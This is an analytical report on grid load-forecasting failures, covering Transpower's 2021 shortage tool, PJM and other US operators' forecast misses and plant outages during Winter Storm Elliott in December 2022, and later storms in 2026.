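The tool was more than 14 years old, and its functional specification dated from 2006 or earlier. Staff had used it about a dozen times in the previous year, always for local shortages involving a few companies. They had practised using it on a wider scale only in annual simulator training. Its local record was no evidence that it would work nationally, much as a load model's accuracy on mild days is little evidence of its accuracy in severe cold.

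Transpower tested the tool after software updates, but only to check that it still produced results. The written procedure told staff to "sanity check results" without explaining what to look for. Comparing each limit with the company's current load would have exposed the worst errors in minutes, though staff were also trying to keep the frequency stable. The same weakness can affect any fallback that staff seldom use, including the backup load forecast used in Texas in December 2022.

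PBA found that Transpower had difficulty releasing control-room staff for training because the desks had to be staffed day and night, and that these staff shared the simulator with project teams. Transpower had never held an industry-wide exercise for a supply shortage. The Electricity Authority also pointed to two earlier events. In 2017 staff misused a rarely used tool for reconnecting parts of the South Island grid. Between August 2017 and April 2018 they entered wrong limits three times for the power link between the two main islands. Reviewers had criticised training and communication after both events. MBIE faulted the Authority for relying too much on Transpower's assessments of itself.

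### Where the reviews disagreed

PBA called the emergency a generation shortage and partly blamed market prices for giving slow-starting plants too little reason to run. In its second review, the Authority blamed poor coordination and denied that there had been too little generation to meet the peak. It argued that Genesis's losses that day showed the incentives were working. Each explanation suited the body behind it, since the Authority oversees the market rules and PBA was working for Transpower. The evening's records support part of each account. Supply was too short to meet the load with normal reserves, but companies could have covered the gap by switching off water heating, without cutting off homes.

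They also disagreed about a rule requiring Transpower to make reasonable efforts to treat companies equitably when it orders disconnections. MBIE believed that this rule had led staff to spread the cut evenly instead of turning first to companies that still had water heating they could switch off, and it wanted the rule changed. The Authority replied that the rule did not apply, because Transpower had ordered companies to reduce demand, not to disconnect customers, and that the rule was flexible enough anyway. The Authority may be right about the law, but the call transcripts MBIE read showed that staff had the rule in mind, and Transpower itself asked for a clarification in March 2022.

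### What changed

On 13 August 2021 Transpower stopped using the tool for national and island-wide shortages. Another grid emergency followed on 17 August. This time Transpower held a conference call with the industry before declaring it and specifically asked companies to switch off water heating and similar load. Transpower (2021) accepted all the recommendations of the Authority's first review, which included a yearly industry-wide exercise and checks that the tool's results are correct.

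The Authority cleared Genesis and Contact of breaching the trading rules but filed a complaint against Transpower with the industry's disciplinary panel. Transpower put off building a new tool until after the winter of 2022. In the meantime, it would first have companies switch off all their water heating and other non-essential load. If that was not enough, it would order each company to cut the same percentage of its current load.

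## The mid-Atlantic grid, December 2022: forecasters adjusted the model and still missed

PJM's grid serves more than 65 million people between Illinois and Virginia. During Winter Storm Elliott, on 23 and 24 December 2022, load peaked about 9,000 MW above the forecast each day. PJM's staff had known for days that severe cold was coming, and they adjusted the forecast by hand. Their adjustments improved the forecast for the 23rd but apparently worsened the one for the 24th. They also overestimated supply. Almost a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable on the morning of the 24th. PJM came close to cutting off customers but did not have to.

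PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes the staff's reasoning in unusual detail. It draws on about 40 hours of group discussion in which staff were asked what had happened and why, not who was to blame, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023). That probably helped them be frank about the load forecast. But PJM was also in settlement talks at the time over $1.8 billion in penalties for power plants that had failed to run. Utility Dive counted roughly 750 plants and other suppliers facing penalties. Any admission that PJM had planned badly might have helped the suppliers' case, so PJM's assessment of its own planning needs more checking than its account of events.

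### From three weather forecasts to one load forecast

Three commercial weather vendors send PJM hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations, starting six days ahead. PJM's software averages them, giving more weight to the vendors with better records. Several load models, all fitted to three years of past data, then each forecast the load, and the software combines their results in a second weighted average. It repeats the process every hour as new weather forecasts and load readings arrive.

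Forecasters call such a combination an ensemble. It reduces errors that differ from model to model, so if one model is 3,000 MW too high and another is 3,000 MW too low, their average is right. But models fitted to the same three mild winters are likely to miss in the same direction when severe cold comes, and the average of two forecasts that are both 9,000 MW too low is also 9,000 MW too low.

Staff are supposed to catch what the ensemble misses. Each day they review the weather and the models' recent errors, consider each model's known biases, and recommend adjustments to the control room. Staff and the control room then settle the next day's forecast together. At least two days before a holiday, staff also look up the models' errors and the weather on the same holiday in earlier years, and calculate a correction for any recurring bias.

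### What the staff changed

On Monday 19 December, the forecast team emailed the control room about the coming blizzard and extreme cold, and met to discuss the holiday forecasts. From Wednesday to Friday, forecasters worked on site with the control-room staff. On Thursday the two groups raised the forecast peak for Friday the 23rd from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW. They had correctly suspected that the models were too low, but the actual peak was 136,010 MW, so their increase was only about a fifth of what was needed.

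On Thursday, the team also made a preliminary forecast for Saturday the 24th, with a peak of 124,000 MW. On Friday, load was running below that day's forecast, and they concluded that the holiday was already reducing demand and would keep doing so on Saturday. Their final forecast for Saturday was 2,277 MW lower, at 121,723 MW, and the holiday explanation probably accounts for much of the reduction.

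In earlier years PJM had more often overestimated load at Christmas than underestimated it, so its forecasters had changed their methods to correct for this. But they had no comparable Christmas on record to base the correction on, and the models had the same gap in their evidence. *Winter Storm Elliott* (Bryson, Bielak and colleagues, 2023), a set of preliminary slides from PJM, shows that load around Christmas was far higher in 2022 than in any of the ten previous years.

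The low load on Friday morning could also have had another cause. Severe cold had reached the western and central parts of PJM's area by then, but not the east. If the front was moving more slowly than the weather vendors had predicted, or if buildings were still warm from the day before, load would start low and then climb as the cold spread, so a low morning load would be no reason to expect low load on Saturday. Comparing actual load with the forecast in the western zones alone, where it was already cold, might have shown which explanation was right.

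Other information that morning pointed towards trouble. TVA, to the southwest, had declared a level 3 emergency at 5:12 a.m., and PJM was sending it emergency power by 6:30. Traders also seem to have expected a difficult Saturday. In the day-ahead market, which closed at 11 a.m. on Friday, they placed virtual (purely financial) bids to buy about 6,500 MW more than they offered to sell for 7 a.m. on Saturday, a position that profits if the real-time price is higher than the day-ahead price. They may have been expecting breakdowns more than high load.

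### When the forecast caught up

*Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023) lists successive versions of PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. on December 24, near the morning peak. The table puts them beside PJM's figures for load and lost generation at roughly the same times.

| Time of forecast | Load at about that time | Generation out | Forecast for 8 a.m. on the 24th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5:45 a.m. | 88,237 MW | 13,449 MW | 119,745 MW |
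| 23 December, 11:45 a.m. | 115,048 MW | 24,032 MW | 119,837 MW |
| 23 December, 5:45 p.m. | 130,856 MW | 33,040 MW | 120,177 MW |
| 23 December, 11:45 p.m. | 124,757 MW | 38,368 MW | 126,155 MW |
| 24 December, 5:45 a.m. | 122,172 MW | 46,036 MW | 129,244 MW |

By 5:45 p.m. on Friday, PJM had declared a level 2 energy emergency alert and load was far above that day's forecast. Yet the forecast for the next morning had risen by only 432 MW in twelve hours. It rose by another 6,000 MW before midnight, but by then staff could do much less about it.

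Friday's forecast was just as slow to change. At 5:45, 9:45 and 11:45 a.m., the forecast for 6 p.m. was exactly 125,475 MW. The models update every hour, so the unchanged number suggests that staff had set it by hand and not revised it. They had good reason to overrule the models, but an adjustment made the day before can keep new information out of the forecast.

Load hardly fell during the night. In the hour ending at 1 a.m. on the 24th it was 124,757 MW, already above the peak PJM had forecast for the day. The overnight low was about 40,000 MW higher than on any Christmas Eve in the previous decade. PJM normally uses the low-demand hours to pump water uphill into its storage reservoirs so that hydro plants can run through the morning peak, but that night it had no power to spare for pumping.

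### The size of the errors

PJM's report compares the forecast and actual peaks for both days.

| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Original or preliminary forecast | 124,600 MW | 124,000 MW |
| Final forecast | 126,968 MW | 121,723 MW |
| Actual peak | 136,010 MW | 131,113 MW |
| Error of the earlier forecast | 11,410 MW (8.4%) | 7,113 MW (5.4%) |
| Error of the final forecast | 9,042 MW (6.6%) | 9,390 MW (7.2%) |

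The first day's adjustment reduced the forecast error by 2,368 MW, and the second day's increased it by 2,277 MW. Over the two days together, PJM would have done about as well with its original forecasts.

The report's summary puts both errors at about 8%, slightly higher than the errors calculated from these figures. Elsewhere, the report gives an evening peak of about 136,000 MW on the 24th, which conflicts with its own comparison and is probably the previous day's peak repeated by mistake.

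News reports described a larger miss. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* put demand 10% above the forecast, and S&P Global (2023) gave a peak of roughly 140,500 MW on the 23rd, compared with 136,010 MW in PJM's report. The difference is probably due to how PJM counted demand response, which is customers' agreed cuts in use. These cuts lower the metered load, so PJM adds them back to calculate what customers would otherwise have used. Metered load peaked at about 134,700 MW, and PJM later estimated from customers' meter data that they had cut about 1,100 MW. The sum is close to the peak in PJM's report.

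When Bryson and colleagues presented their slides in January, PJM had only estimates of these cuts to add to the metered load. The companies that manage the customers had promised cuts of 4,336 MW. Adding that amount gives about 139,000 MW, which closes most of the gap between the metered load and the figure in the press. The higher peak therefore probably includes cuts that customers never made. S&P Global also describes its figure of 140,500 MW as 8% higher than a forecast of 127,000 MW, but it is 10.6% higher.

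### A combination missing from the data

PJM said in a statement to S&P Global that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23", citing the combination of sudden cold, a holiday and a weekend. The models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which covered three Christmases. Christmas Eve didn't fall on a Saturday in any of those years, and had last done so in 2016. The data also contained no cold this severe. In some places the temperature fell by 29°F in twelve hours, while the previous PJM record was a 22°F drop in 2014.

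Staff had years of practice correcting the models for mild holidays. The usual holiday correction lowers the forecast, but the severe cold was a reason to raise it.

PJM staff also checked federal statistics on electric heating to see whether customers had changed, and found no shift large enough to explain the miss. If they are right, the way load responds to cold had not changed much, but the models had no data on how load responds in those conditions.

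A peak of 136,010 MW was unprecedented at Christmas but ordinary for a winter, almost exactly equal to PJM's 50/50 forecast for the season. Sotkiewicz lists PJM's ten highest winter peaks, all of them slightly or well above this one. The most recent was on 31 January 2019, a few months before the training data began. PJM used only three years of history, which excluded all ten. A short history keeps the data current, but it left the models with fewer examples of severe cold than PJM had in its records.

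Sotkiewicz argues that staff should have used those records: "Forget about the calendar…look at the weather." He offers 30 January 2014 as a comparison, when the peak was 136,437 MW, within 0.3% of the peak on 23 December 2022. Some of this closeness is luck, because he chose the comparison after the event, and other cold days on his list reached 143,000 MW. The same figure would have been about 5,300 MW too high as a forecast for the 24th. Since the 24th was the coldest day of the storm, its lower load suggests that the holiday and weekend did reduce demand, but by much less than the staff assumed. Even so, a forecast based on a table of old peaks would have had a smaller error than PJM's on both days, and on the 24th it would have erred on the safe side.

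### The missing power plants

PJM judged whether it had enough generation by adding up what plant owners reported as available and allowing for some breakdowns. For the 23rd, this came to about 158,000 MW against a forecast peak of 127,000 MW. PJM describes the margin as almost 29,000 MW in one place and over 30,000 MW in another. About 16,000 MW of the capacity consisted of unscheduled gas turbines that their owners listed as able to start at short notice.

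PJM expected 5 to 10% of generation to fail in bitter cold. In the two previous winters, the highest rates had been 7.9% and 7.6%. The rate had reached 22% during the polar vortex of January 2014, but PJM had since introduced winter checklists for plants and heavy penalties for failing to run in an emergency. Before this storm, owners of about 99% of generation confirmed that they had completed a checklist. PJM had reason to think its plants were better prepared than in 2014, but no storm had yet tested the penalties on this scale.

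On the 24th the failure rate reached 24%, or about 47,000 MW. PJM sometimes uses this figure for breakdowns alone and sometimes for a total that includes late-starting plants and the pumped-storage hydro it could not refill. At a 10% failure rate, PJM would have lost about 19,600 MW. It lost some 27,000 MW more than that, a difference nearly three times the error in the load forecast.

PJM's staff found out about most of these failures too late to plan around them. In 92% of cases the owner gave less than an hour's notice or none, and PJM often learned that a plant could not run only when staff phoned to ask for power. PJM had told owners to update their plants' settings in its scheduling system as the cold approached. For the 23rd, only 37 of 578 gas-fired generators reported that they would need more notice than usual. The system counted the rest as available with the usual notice, whether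 or not they had gas.

After the Texas blackouts of 2021, PJM also asked Appalachian gas producers about supply. They said their wells and processing plants could withstand cold much better than those further south, and evidence from past cold snaps, including some colder than this one, supported them. PJM therefore expected to lose 2 to 3 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The actual loss was 10 to 11 billion, or about 30% of the region's production. This error was harder to avoid than the one in the load forecast, because checking older records would not have helped.

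Demand response also fell short. Customers delivered 1,100 MW of the promised 4,336 MW on the 23rd, and 2,400 MW of about 7,400 MW on the 24th. The holiday may partly explain this. These customers agree to cut their use to a fixed level, so a factory already closed for Christmas could meet its obligation without switching anything off.

### Was the plan prudent?

PJM maintains that it planned prudently with the information it had, and its planning figures support that. For December 24 it counted on 155,700 MW, about 24,600 MW more than the actual peak. Even with the error in the load forecast, PJM would have had roughly 9,000 MW to spare if 10% of that capacity had failed. PJM adds that its staff could not have known about frozen equipment and missing fuel unless the plant owners told them.

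This defence is reasonable for the 23rd but weaker for the 24th, because by then PJM had evidence against its own assumptions. From about 2 p.m. on Friday the 23rd, plants were breaking down or failing to start at a rate of 1,800 MW an hour, and their owners' reports had been unreliable all day. PJM still included 9,500 MW of gas turbines that it had not scheduled in its total for Saturday, again on their owners' word. Gas for Saturday through Tuesday had traded on Friday morning, and a plant with no instruction from PJM by then had little reason to buy any.

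Because the load forecast led PJM to expect a large surplus, it did not order slow-starting plants to get ready or recall any from maintenance. On Friday evening, staff considered starting about 3,000 MW of slow plants, but it was too late. Another 1,692 MW was undergoing maintenance that PJM could interrupt only with 72 hours' notice. The combined capacity of these plants equaled about half of Friday's forecast error, though some of them would probably have failed, as other plants did.

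Sotkiewicz thinks PJM should have committed far more plants early on. He lists about 1,600 MW of extra capacity that it called up by 5 p.m. on the 23rd, none of it the day before. PJM reports 3,168 MW of additional commitments for the 23rd. Either amount is small compared with a miss of 9,042 MW. Sotkiewicz was not a neutral critic, since he argued in the same talk that the penalties on plant owners were too high, but PJM's own figures largely support him on this point.

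PJM also points out that it avoided rotating blackouts. At 4:58 p.m. on the 23rd a large generator tripped, and PJM took 15 minutes and 52 seconds to recover, just over the 15 minutes that the reliability standard allows. About half an hour later it was nearly 3,000 MW short of the supply it needed to balance its area. At 7:30 the next morning, it told transmission line owners to be ready to cut load. PJM writes that if it had lost another large unit or its imports from New York, it would have considered lowering the voltage across the grid, which would have saved about 1,700 MW. The only step left after that was load shedding. During the storm, Energy Connects' *Millions of Americans Urged to Cut Power Use and Keep Grid Stable* (2022) quoted Michael Bryson, PJM's head of system operations, calling rotating blackouts "a real potential risk". PJM had also cut exports to neighbours, some of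 which were already shedding load.

Kentucky Power, a utility that buys its electricity through PJM, later told its state regulator that the absence of supply outages was "dispositive" proof of adequate service. But PJM could have made the same decisions, lost one more large plant and had to cut off customers. The absence of outages is some evidence of how well PJM's staff handled the emergency, but much weaker evidence of how good the forecasts and assumptions that led to it were.

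### What PJM changed

Only one of PJM's 30 recommendations deals directly with the load forecast. It calls for evaluating possible improvements to forecasting in extreme weather, with independent and peer analysis. PJM brought in an outside party to help, and PJM (2024) lists an evaluation of short-term forecasting among the actions PJM took in 2023. According to Energy Central, PJM also added a variable for extreme cold to its load modelling, but for the ten-year forecast rather than the next-day forecast that staff use.

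Another recommendation, that PJM look for triggers to raise its operating reserve before the day begins, may prove more useful. Triggers could include extreme temperatures, unusually fast changes in temperature, or doubts about load and generators. On 19 December, PJM's staff knew that extreme cold was coming at Christmas, but not how wrong the load forecast would be. They could have applied such a rule knowing only about the cold. The additional reserve would cost money on the many occasions when nothing went wrong, and it would help only if it were more dependable than the reserve PJM thought it had in 2022.

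In May 2023, PJM raised one of its reserve requirements to 1.3 times the output of the largest single source it might lose. A 30% increase on the 1,667 MW of fast-responding reserve it required during the storm is about 500 MW, which helps when a single source breaks down but not with a 9,000 MW forecast error.

PJM did better in the next cold spell, in January 2024. PA Environment Daily (2024) reported that PJM's forecasts were consistently within 3% of the actual peak and that forced outages reached 16,119 MW, about a third of the 2022 figure. The cold came well after Christmas, so staff did not have to weigh its effect on demand against that of a holiday.

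## Other grid operators in the December 2022 storm

The cold front that reached PJM on 23 December 2022 had crossed Texas and the central plains the day before, and by the 24th the cold covered the Carolinas. Within three days, grid operators with different models, staff and customers had to forecast load in the same storm, so the operators can be roughly compared. Almost all of them forecast too little load. Six grid areas in the Southeast shed load, but the size of the forecast errors does not explain which areas did, since Texas had one of the largest errors and still had power to spare.

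The table combines figures from TVA's *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report*, PJM's review, and S&P Global (2023), which collected its figures from operators. ERCOT runs the Texas grid, and MISO runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South.

| Grid operator | Date | Day-ahead forecast | Actual peak | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 5,883 MW (8.0%) |
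| ERCOT | 23 December | about 71,000 MW | 73,910 MW | about 3,000 MW (4%) |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | 5,883 MW (5.6%) |
| TVA | 23 December | 31,163 MW | 33,425 MW | 2,262 MW (6.8%) |
| PJM | 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 9,042 MW (6.6%) |

The identical errors of 5,883 MW are a coincidence. SPP reported an error of 9% but not the forecast itself. TVA's error was probably larger than 6.8%, because some industrial customers cut their use at TVA's request and its peak figure does not seem to add those cuts back.

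Forecasts made several days ahead were worse. FERC and NERC calculated that forecasts made one to four days ahead for the eight hardest-hit operators were off by an average of about 11.3% for 23 December and 8.5% for 24 December.

The operators' forecasts were not independent, because Itron, a software company, supplies the tools used to forecast about 65% of the peak load across nine North American grid operators, and most of the eight hardest-hit operators fitted their models to only three years of data. The operators also differed in how cold their areas became and how many of their customers heat with electricity, so a smaller error does not necessarily mean a better model.

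### Cold that the models had little data for

MISO told S&P Global that no December day in its historical data came close to the temperatures expected for the 23rd. Its staff could have made this comparison before the storm, since it requires only the forecast and the historical record. MISO did not mention January or February, when severe cold is more common and closer matches may exist.

For its winter assessment, TVA used the 24 hourly regressions described earlier and also assumed that the most extreme weather would come in January. The load on 23 December was 3,130 MW above TVA's 50/50 peak but 938 MW below its 90/10 peak. The assessment had therefore covered a load that high, but not in December. Another operator, which FERC and NERC do not name, planned to cover a difficult January with 1,519 MW of imports and interruptible supply, but planned only 505 MW for December.

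TVA used commercial tools, including Itron's, to forecast the next day's load. TVA concluded that the tools had predicted neither the load nor the risks accurately and recommended a review of when to install "necessary software updates".

SPP said it lacked data on how extreme wind chill affects load. Wind increases heating load by pushing cold air into buildings through cracks. A 1977 study that FERC and NERC cite attributes 30 to 75% of the winter heating load in homes to such leaks. A model that uses only temperature would predict the same load for a calm night and an equally cold windy one. SPP also said its models may have lowered the load forecast to account for predicted snow and ice that never came.

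Several operators also mentioned how fast the temperature fell. In TVA's area it dropped 46°F in five hours. Electric heaters normally switch on and off, so only some of those in a neighbourhood draw power at any moment. After a sudden drop they run continuously to keep up, so more of them draw power at once. Load also stayed high overnight. TVA set its weekend load record at 2 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday the 24th.

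### A software upgrade in Texas

ERCOT normally forecasts load with its own models, which it runs in Itron's software. A new version of the software went live on 6 December, sixteen days before the storm. According to ERCOT (2023), the new version treated holidays differently, and the models began to subtract the usual holiday reduction twice. Staff saw that the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low and switched to backup models from outside vendors.

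The backup forecasts were also too low. ERCOT forecaster Calvin Opheim said that General Electric's backup could use only one weather provider and made larger errors than the Itron models would have made if they had been working. General Electric replied that operators could depend on its software "even in extreme weather events" and that the company was helping ERCOT configure it.

Itron denied that its software was at fault. Frank Monforte, its director of forecasting solutions, told S&P Global that he understood ERCOT had chosen other forecasts because it had not had a chance to test the new features thoroughly. Both companies agree that ERCOT did not use the Itron forecasts during the storm. On either account, ERCOT entered the winter with a main model it could not yet trust and a weaker fallback.

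ERCOT attributes its forecast errors during the storm mainly to the software upgrade. The weather forecast also contributed to the largest error, on 22 December, when the front reached the major cities several hours early and temperatures fell more sharply than forecast. ERCOT does not say how much of that day's error came from each cause.

ERCOT also published its successive forecasts for 8 a.m. on the next two days.

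| When ERCOT made the forecast | For 24 December | Error | For 25 December | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days ahead | 64,153 MW | 2.2% | 47,961 MW | 21.2% |
| Four days ahead | 63,400 MW | 3.3% | 50,523 MW | 17.0% |
| Three days ahead | 62,479 MW | 4.7% | 56,804 MW | 6.7% |
| Two days ahead | 64,034 MW | 2.3% | 59,128 MW | 2.9% |
| One day ahead | 64,614 MW | 1.5% | 58,262 MW | 4.3% |
| Actual load | 65,570 MW | | 60,870 MW | |

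All ten forecasts were too low. Anyone who used the four-day forecast to choose which plants to run on Christmas Day would have planned for about 10,000 MW too little. The double-counted holiday may explain part of that error, but the weather forecasts also changed a good deal from one run to the next.

During the storm, energy analyst Doug Lewin wrote that load had exceeded ERCOT's forecasts by 13,000 MW and called this "an egregious mistake", according to Utility Dive. That gap is more than twice the day-ahead error at either day's peak, so Lewin may have used an earlier forecast or a different hour.

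Despite these errors, ERCOT's operating reserve never fell below 4,052 MW, which is above the 2,300 MW level at which ERCOT declares its first alert. Plant owners had committed most of the capacity themselves. Nearly 20,000 MW was out at the worst point, but cold or lack of fuel caused only about 4,500 MW of that. The cold was also milder than in February 2021.

One adjustment by operators in Texas helped. ERCOT's meteorologists suspected that the usual wind and solar forecasts would be too high in the storm, and staff switched to more cautious versions. The usual wind forecast would have been slightly too high for the evening peak on December 22. The cautious solar forecast was still too high, but by less than the usual one.

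### New England's accurate forecast

ISO New England, which runs the grid in six northeastern states, forecast its peak demand accurately. Its spokesperson, Matt Kakley, could not "point to something specific" that explained this but offered two possible reasons. New Englanders rely less on electricity for heating, and temperatures there may have been closer to normal, which would have given the model more comparable days. Either would have made the forecast easier. The operator's forecasts for hours of lower demand were worse, because the Arctic air moved further east than expected.

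Despite the good forecast, ISO New England declared a level 1 energy emergency alert on the evening of 24 December, after more than 2,000 MW of generation failed and imports from Quebec fell by over 1,000 MW.

### Why neighbours could not help

Several operators had planned to buy power from their neighbours if they ran short. Santee Cooper's 90/10 peak was 6,000 MW, against 5,237 MW of generation and 626 MW of demand cuts that customers had agreed to, which left 137 MW to find elsewhere. Santee Cooper also had an arrangement to share reserves with Duke Energy's two grid areas in the Carolinas and with Dominion Energy South Carolina. This works well when one member loses a plant, but on the morning of 24 December all four members were in a level 3 emergency.

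Before the winter, SERC, the reliability organisation for the Southeast, simulated sending 12,000 MW from PJM to MISO's southern region and found that operators could manage any resulting transmission problems. But SERC tested only whether the lines could carry the power, and assumed that PJM would have 12,000 MW to send. During the storm, PJM was cutting much smaller exports to supply its own customers.

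At 4:29 p.m. on 23 December, PJM stopped sending 400 MW to LG&E/KU, which led to blackouts in Kentucky. TVA supplied the 400 MW instead, although it was at alert level 2 itself. By 6 p.m. TVA needed the power back, and LG&E/KU began shedding load, the first time it had done so in an energy emergency. About 54,600 of its customers lost power.

The table lists the largest amount each grid area shed, from figures in FERC and NERC's inquiry.

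| Grid area | Largest load shed | Time (Eastern) | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG&E/KU | over 300 MW | 23 December, from 5:58 p.m. | PJM and then TVA withdrew 400 MW |
| TVA | about 3,200 MW | 24 December, 6:12 a.m. | Neighbours cut off purchases |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | 1,000 MW | 24 December, 7:10 a.m. | PJM cut its exports |
| Duke Energy Progress | 961 MW | 24 December, 7:56 a.m. | Sellers cut purchases at 6:06 a.m. |
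| Santee Cooper | 86 MW | 24 December, 7:18 a.m. | Neighbours had little to spare |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | 95 MW | 24 December, 8:00 a.m. | A purchase of 100 MW ended the cut in nine minutes |

These cuts add up to about 5,600 MW, although they did not all happen at once. The inquiry gives the total as over 5,400 MW, the most that operators had ever deliberately cut in the Eastern Interconnection. About 500,000 of Duke's customers lost power in rotating outages.

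The storm was about 2,000 miles wide, and load peaked within 36 hours everywhere from the central plains to the Atlantic. S&P Global reported that MISO's outages rose from about 30,000 MW on the 22nd to 50,000 MW on the 24th, which left southeastern utilities with few sellers. Most of the help came from places with less severe cold or less strained supply. Florida Power & Light sent 1,000 MW to Southern Company, which serves much of Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, and Southern was then able to sell the 100 MW that ended Dominion's cut.

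At 4:25 a.m. on December 24, the frequency of the whole Eastern Interconnection fell to 59.936 Hz, just below its normal band. FERC and NERC were concerned that another large failure could have made the grid unstable, and they called for a study of how close it had come to instability. They also recommended that regions assess such storms jointly and that buyers of power check how firm their "firm" power purchases are.

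### TVA hour by hour

At TVA, the load forecast, plant failures and imports affected one another over two days. Times here are Eastern, an hour ahead of those in TVA's report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 December | TVA forecast 31,163 MW for the next day, about 90% of its available supply |
| 23 December, about 1:00 a.m. | Plants began to fail |
| 5:30 a.m. | Load was nearly 1,500 MW above the forecast |
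| 5:48 a.m. | TVA called on industrial customers, who cut their use by 1,612 MW |
| 6:12 a.m. | TVA declared a level 3 alert and got emergency power from PJM, MISO, Duke and Southern |
| 9:38 a.m. | PJM halved its 500 MW of emergency power because a line had reached its limit |
| 10:00 a.m. | TVA had lost 6,705 MW of generation |
| 10:31 a.m. | TVA ordered its first load shedding ever, 5% of peak load |
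| 12:43 p.m. | TVA ended the cuts as plants came back |
| 5:18 p.m. | TVA returned to level 3 as neighbours reduced their exports |
| 8:00 p.m. | Load peaked at 33,425 MW |
| 24 December, 5:51 a.m. | Neighbours had cut off purchases, and TVA again ordered a 5% cut |
| 6:12 a.m. | TVA raised the cut to 10% |
| 11:30 a.m. | TVA ended the cuts |

TVA's generation losses on the first morning were about three times as large as its underestimate of that day's peak demand. Its winter assessment had allowed for 2,800 MW of unplanned outages, less than half of the actual amount.

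By Friday night TVA's staff had a more realistic forecast of Saturday's load. They expected to need 6% more than TVA's available supply, and they bought 20% from other areas to leave a margin. But the purchases came from neighbours that were also in the cold, several of which had reduced their exports on Friday. When TVA lost these imports early on Saturday, it had to cut twice as much load as the day before.

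TVA attributes its load shedding to plants that were not designed for such weather and to the loss of purchased power. It classes load forecasting as an "improvement opportunity" rather than a cause. TVA was reviewing itself, but the amounts of power lost support that ranking. Its planned changes include clearer internal warnings about its dependence on purchased power and better coordination between seasonal load forecasters and grid operators.

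### Planning for forecast errors

SPP instead estimated how wrong its forecasts might be. Each day its Uncertainty Response Team takes past errors in load forecasts, wind forecasts and plant availability from similar weather and applies them to every hour of the coming week. The team then shows the control room a typical case, a 90/10 case and a more extreme one. If even the typical case shows a shortage, staff know they probably need more plants.

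On 21 December SPP used this process to commit plants for the next two days, and on the 22nd and 23rd it committed more for Christmas Eve and Christmas Day. The committed plants included several thousand megawatts of gas plants, some of which could have started at short notice but needed time to buy fuel before the holiday.

SPP shed only 29 MW of load, and it did so because of a local voltage problem in Missouri. This is weak evidence for the method, since SPP also had up to 17,900 MW of wind power on December 22 and twice cut exports to protect its reserves. It needed far more gas generation than it had committed early from short-notice plants. The method also has the same gap as the load models, because a historical record with no comparable wind chill has no forecast errors from those conditions.

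FERC and NERC recommended that other operators consider similar assessments and pay plants that prepare to run even if they aren't needed. Starting plants before the cold arrives also reveals faults while there is time to respond. In PJM, 70.5% of units that had been idle for at least four weeks had an outage in the storm, compared with 45.5% of those that had run more recently. Idle plants tend to be older, so idleness may not have caused the outages, but an early start would still have exposed some of the failures.

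The inquiry also found that operators who understood what drives load in severe cold made better load forecasts than those who treated an outside vendor's forecast as a "black box". It recommended studying past forecast errors and described combining smart-meter data with AI as a promising way to learn what makes up customers' load.

### Average error and large misses

Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for FERC and the Texas utility regulator, told S&P Global that judging forecasts by their average error, or MAPE, was "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Errors in this storm reached 9%, three times the usual target. But PJM's error for the daily peak exceeded 3% on only one day between 1 and 23 December, so its average for those weeks could still have looked good.

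Judging by the average can even favour the more dangerous forecast. Suppose that load peaks at 30,000 MW on each of ten days and the operator holds 2,000 MW of reserve. Forecaster A is 3% too low every day, or 900 MW, which the reserve covers. Forecaster B is 1% too low on nine days and 9% too low on the tenth, a miss of 2,700 MW. B's MAPE is 1.8% and A's is 3%, but only B leaves the operator short of power, by 700 MW. A measure closer to the harm would count only the load that the reserve cannot cover:

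shortfall = actual load − forecast load − reserve, or zero if the result is negative

Comparing forecast errors leaves out plant failures, which is why TVA had to shed load and ERCOT did not, even though ERCOT's error was larger in percentage terms, at 8%.

Silverstein also wants an industry standard for forecast accuracy, which does not exist. A standard for extreme days would be hard to write because each operator has so few of them. A standard that penalised only underestimates would encourage operators to raise every forecast. Travis Kavulla of NRG Energy, a power producer, said grid operators already tend to overestimate load and may commit unneeded plants. Producers have a financial interest in avoiding this, since surplus plants tend to lower prices, but ERCOT agrees that its day-ahead forecast is usually too high.

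Forecasts miss record peaks partly because ordinary regression estimates an average load, while a peak day usually combines extreme weather with an unexplained jump in demand. The Brattle Group's *Quantile Regression for Peak Demand Forecasting* found that ordinary regression underestimated annual peaks by nearly 5% on average across 32 utility zones. The finding covers only yearly peaks, but the same effect probably enlarges the errors in any comparison that picks out record days. The Brattle Group proposes quantile regression, which estimates the load that has a chosen chance, such as 10%, of being exceeded. Operators could use this estimate to decide how much reserve to hold, but if the model had no data from severe cold, its estimate of how high load could go would still be a guess.

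## The United States, early 2026: the next severe test

Winter Storm Fern brought snow, ice and severe cold to the eastern two-thirds of the United States from 23 January 2026, and Winter Storm Gianna followed within days. About a million people lost power because ice brought trees down on local lines, but no grid operator shed load. Since December 2022, operators had begun to start plants earlier and hold more in reserve. PJM and ERCOT, which had both forecast far too little load in 2022, this time forecast too much.

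### Fewer power plant failures

FERC and NERC published the official assessment, *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, on 10 September 2026. In its announcement, FERC credited the grid with "strong performance" and described generator outages as comparable in size to those of January 2025. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, cited the same report for a sharp fall in outages. Both accounts can be right if the fall is measured from storms before January 2025.

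Unplanned outages across the Eastern and Texas grids peaked at a combined 71,022 MW in January 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. In December 2022, the Eastern grid alone lost 90,500 MW. Operators shed no load in January 2025, and RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Gerri* reports no major incidents in January 2024. Winter Storm Fern therefore followed two severe Januaries that had also gone fairly well.

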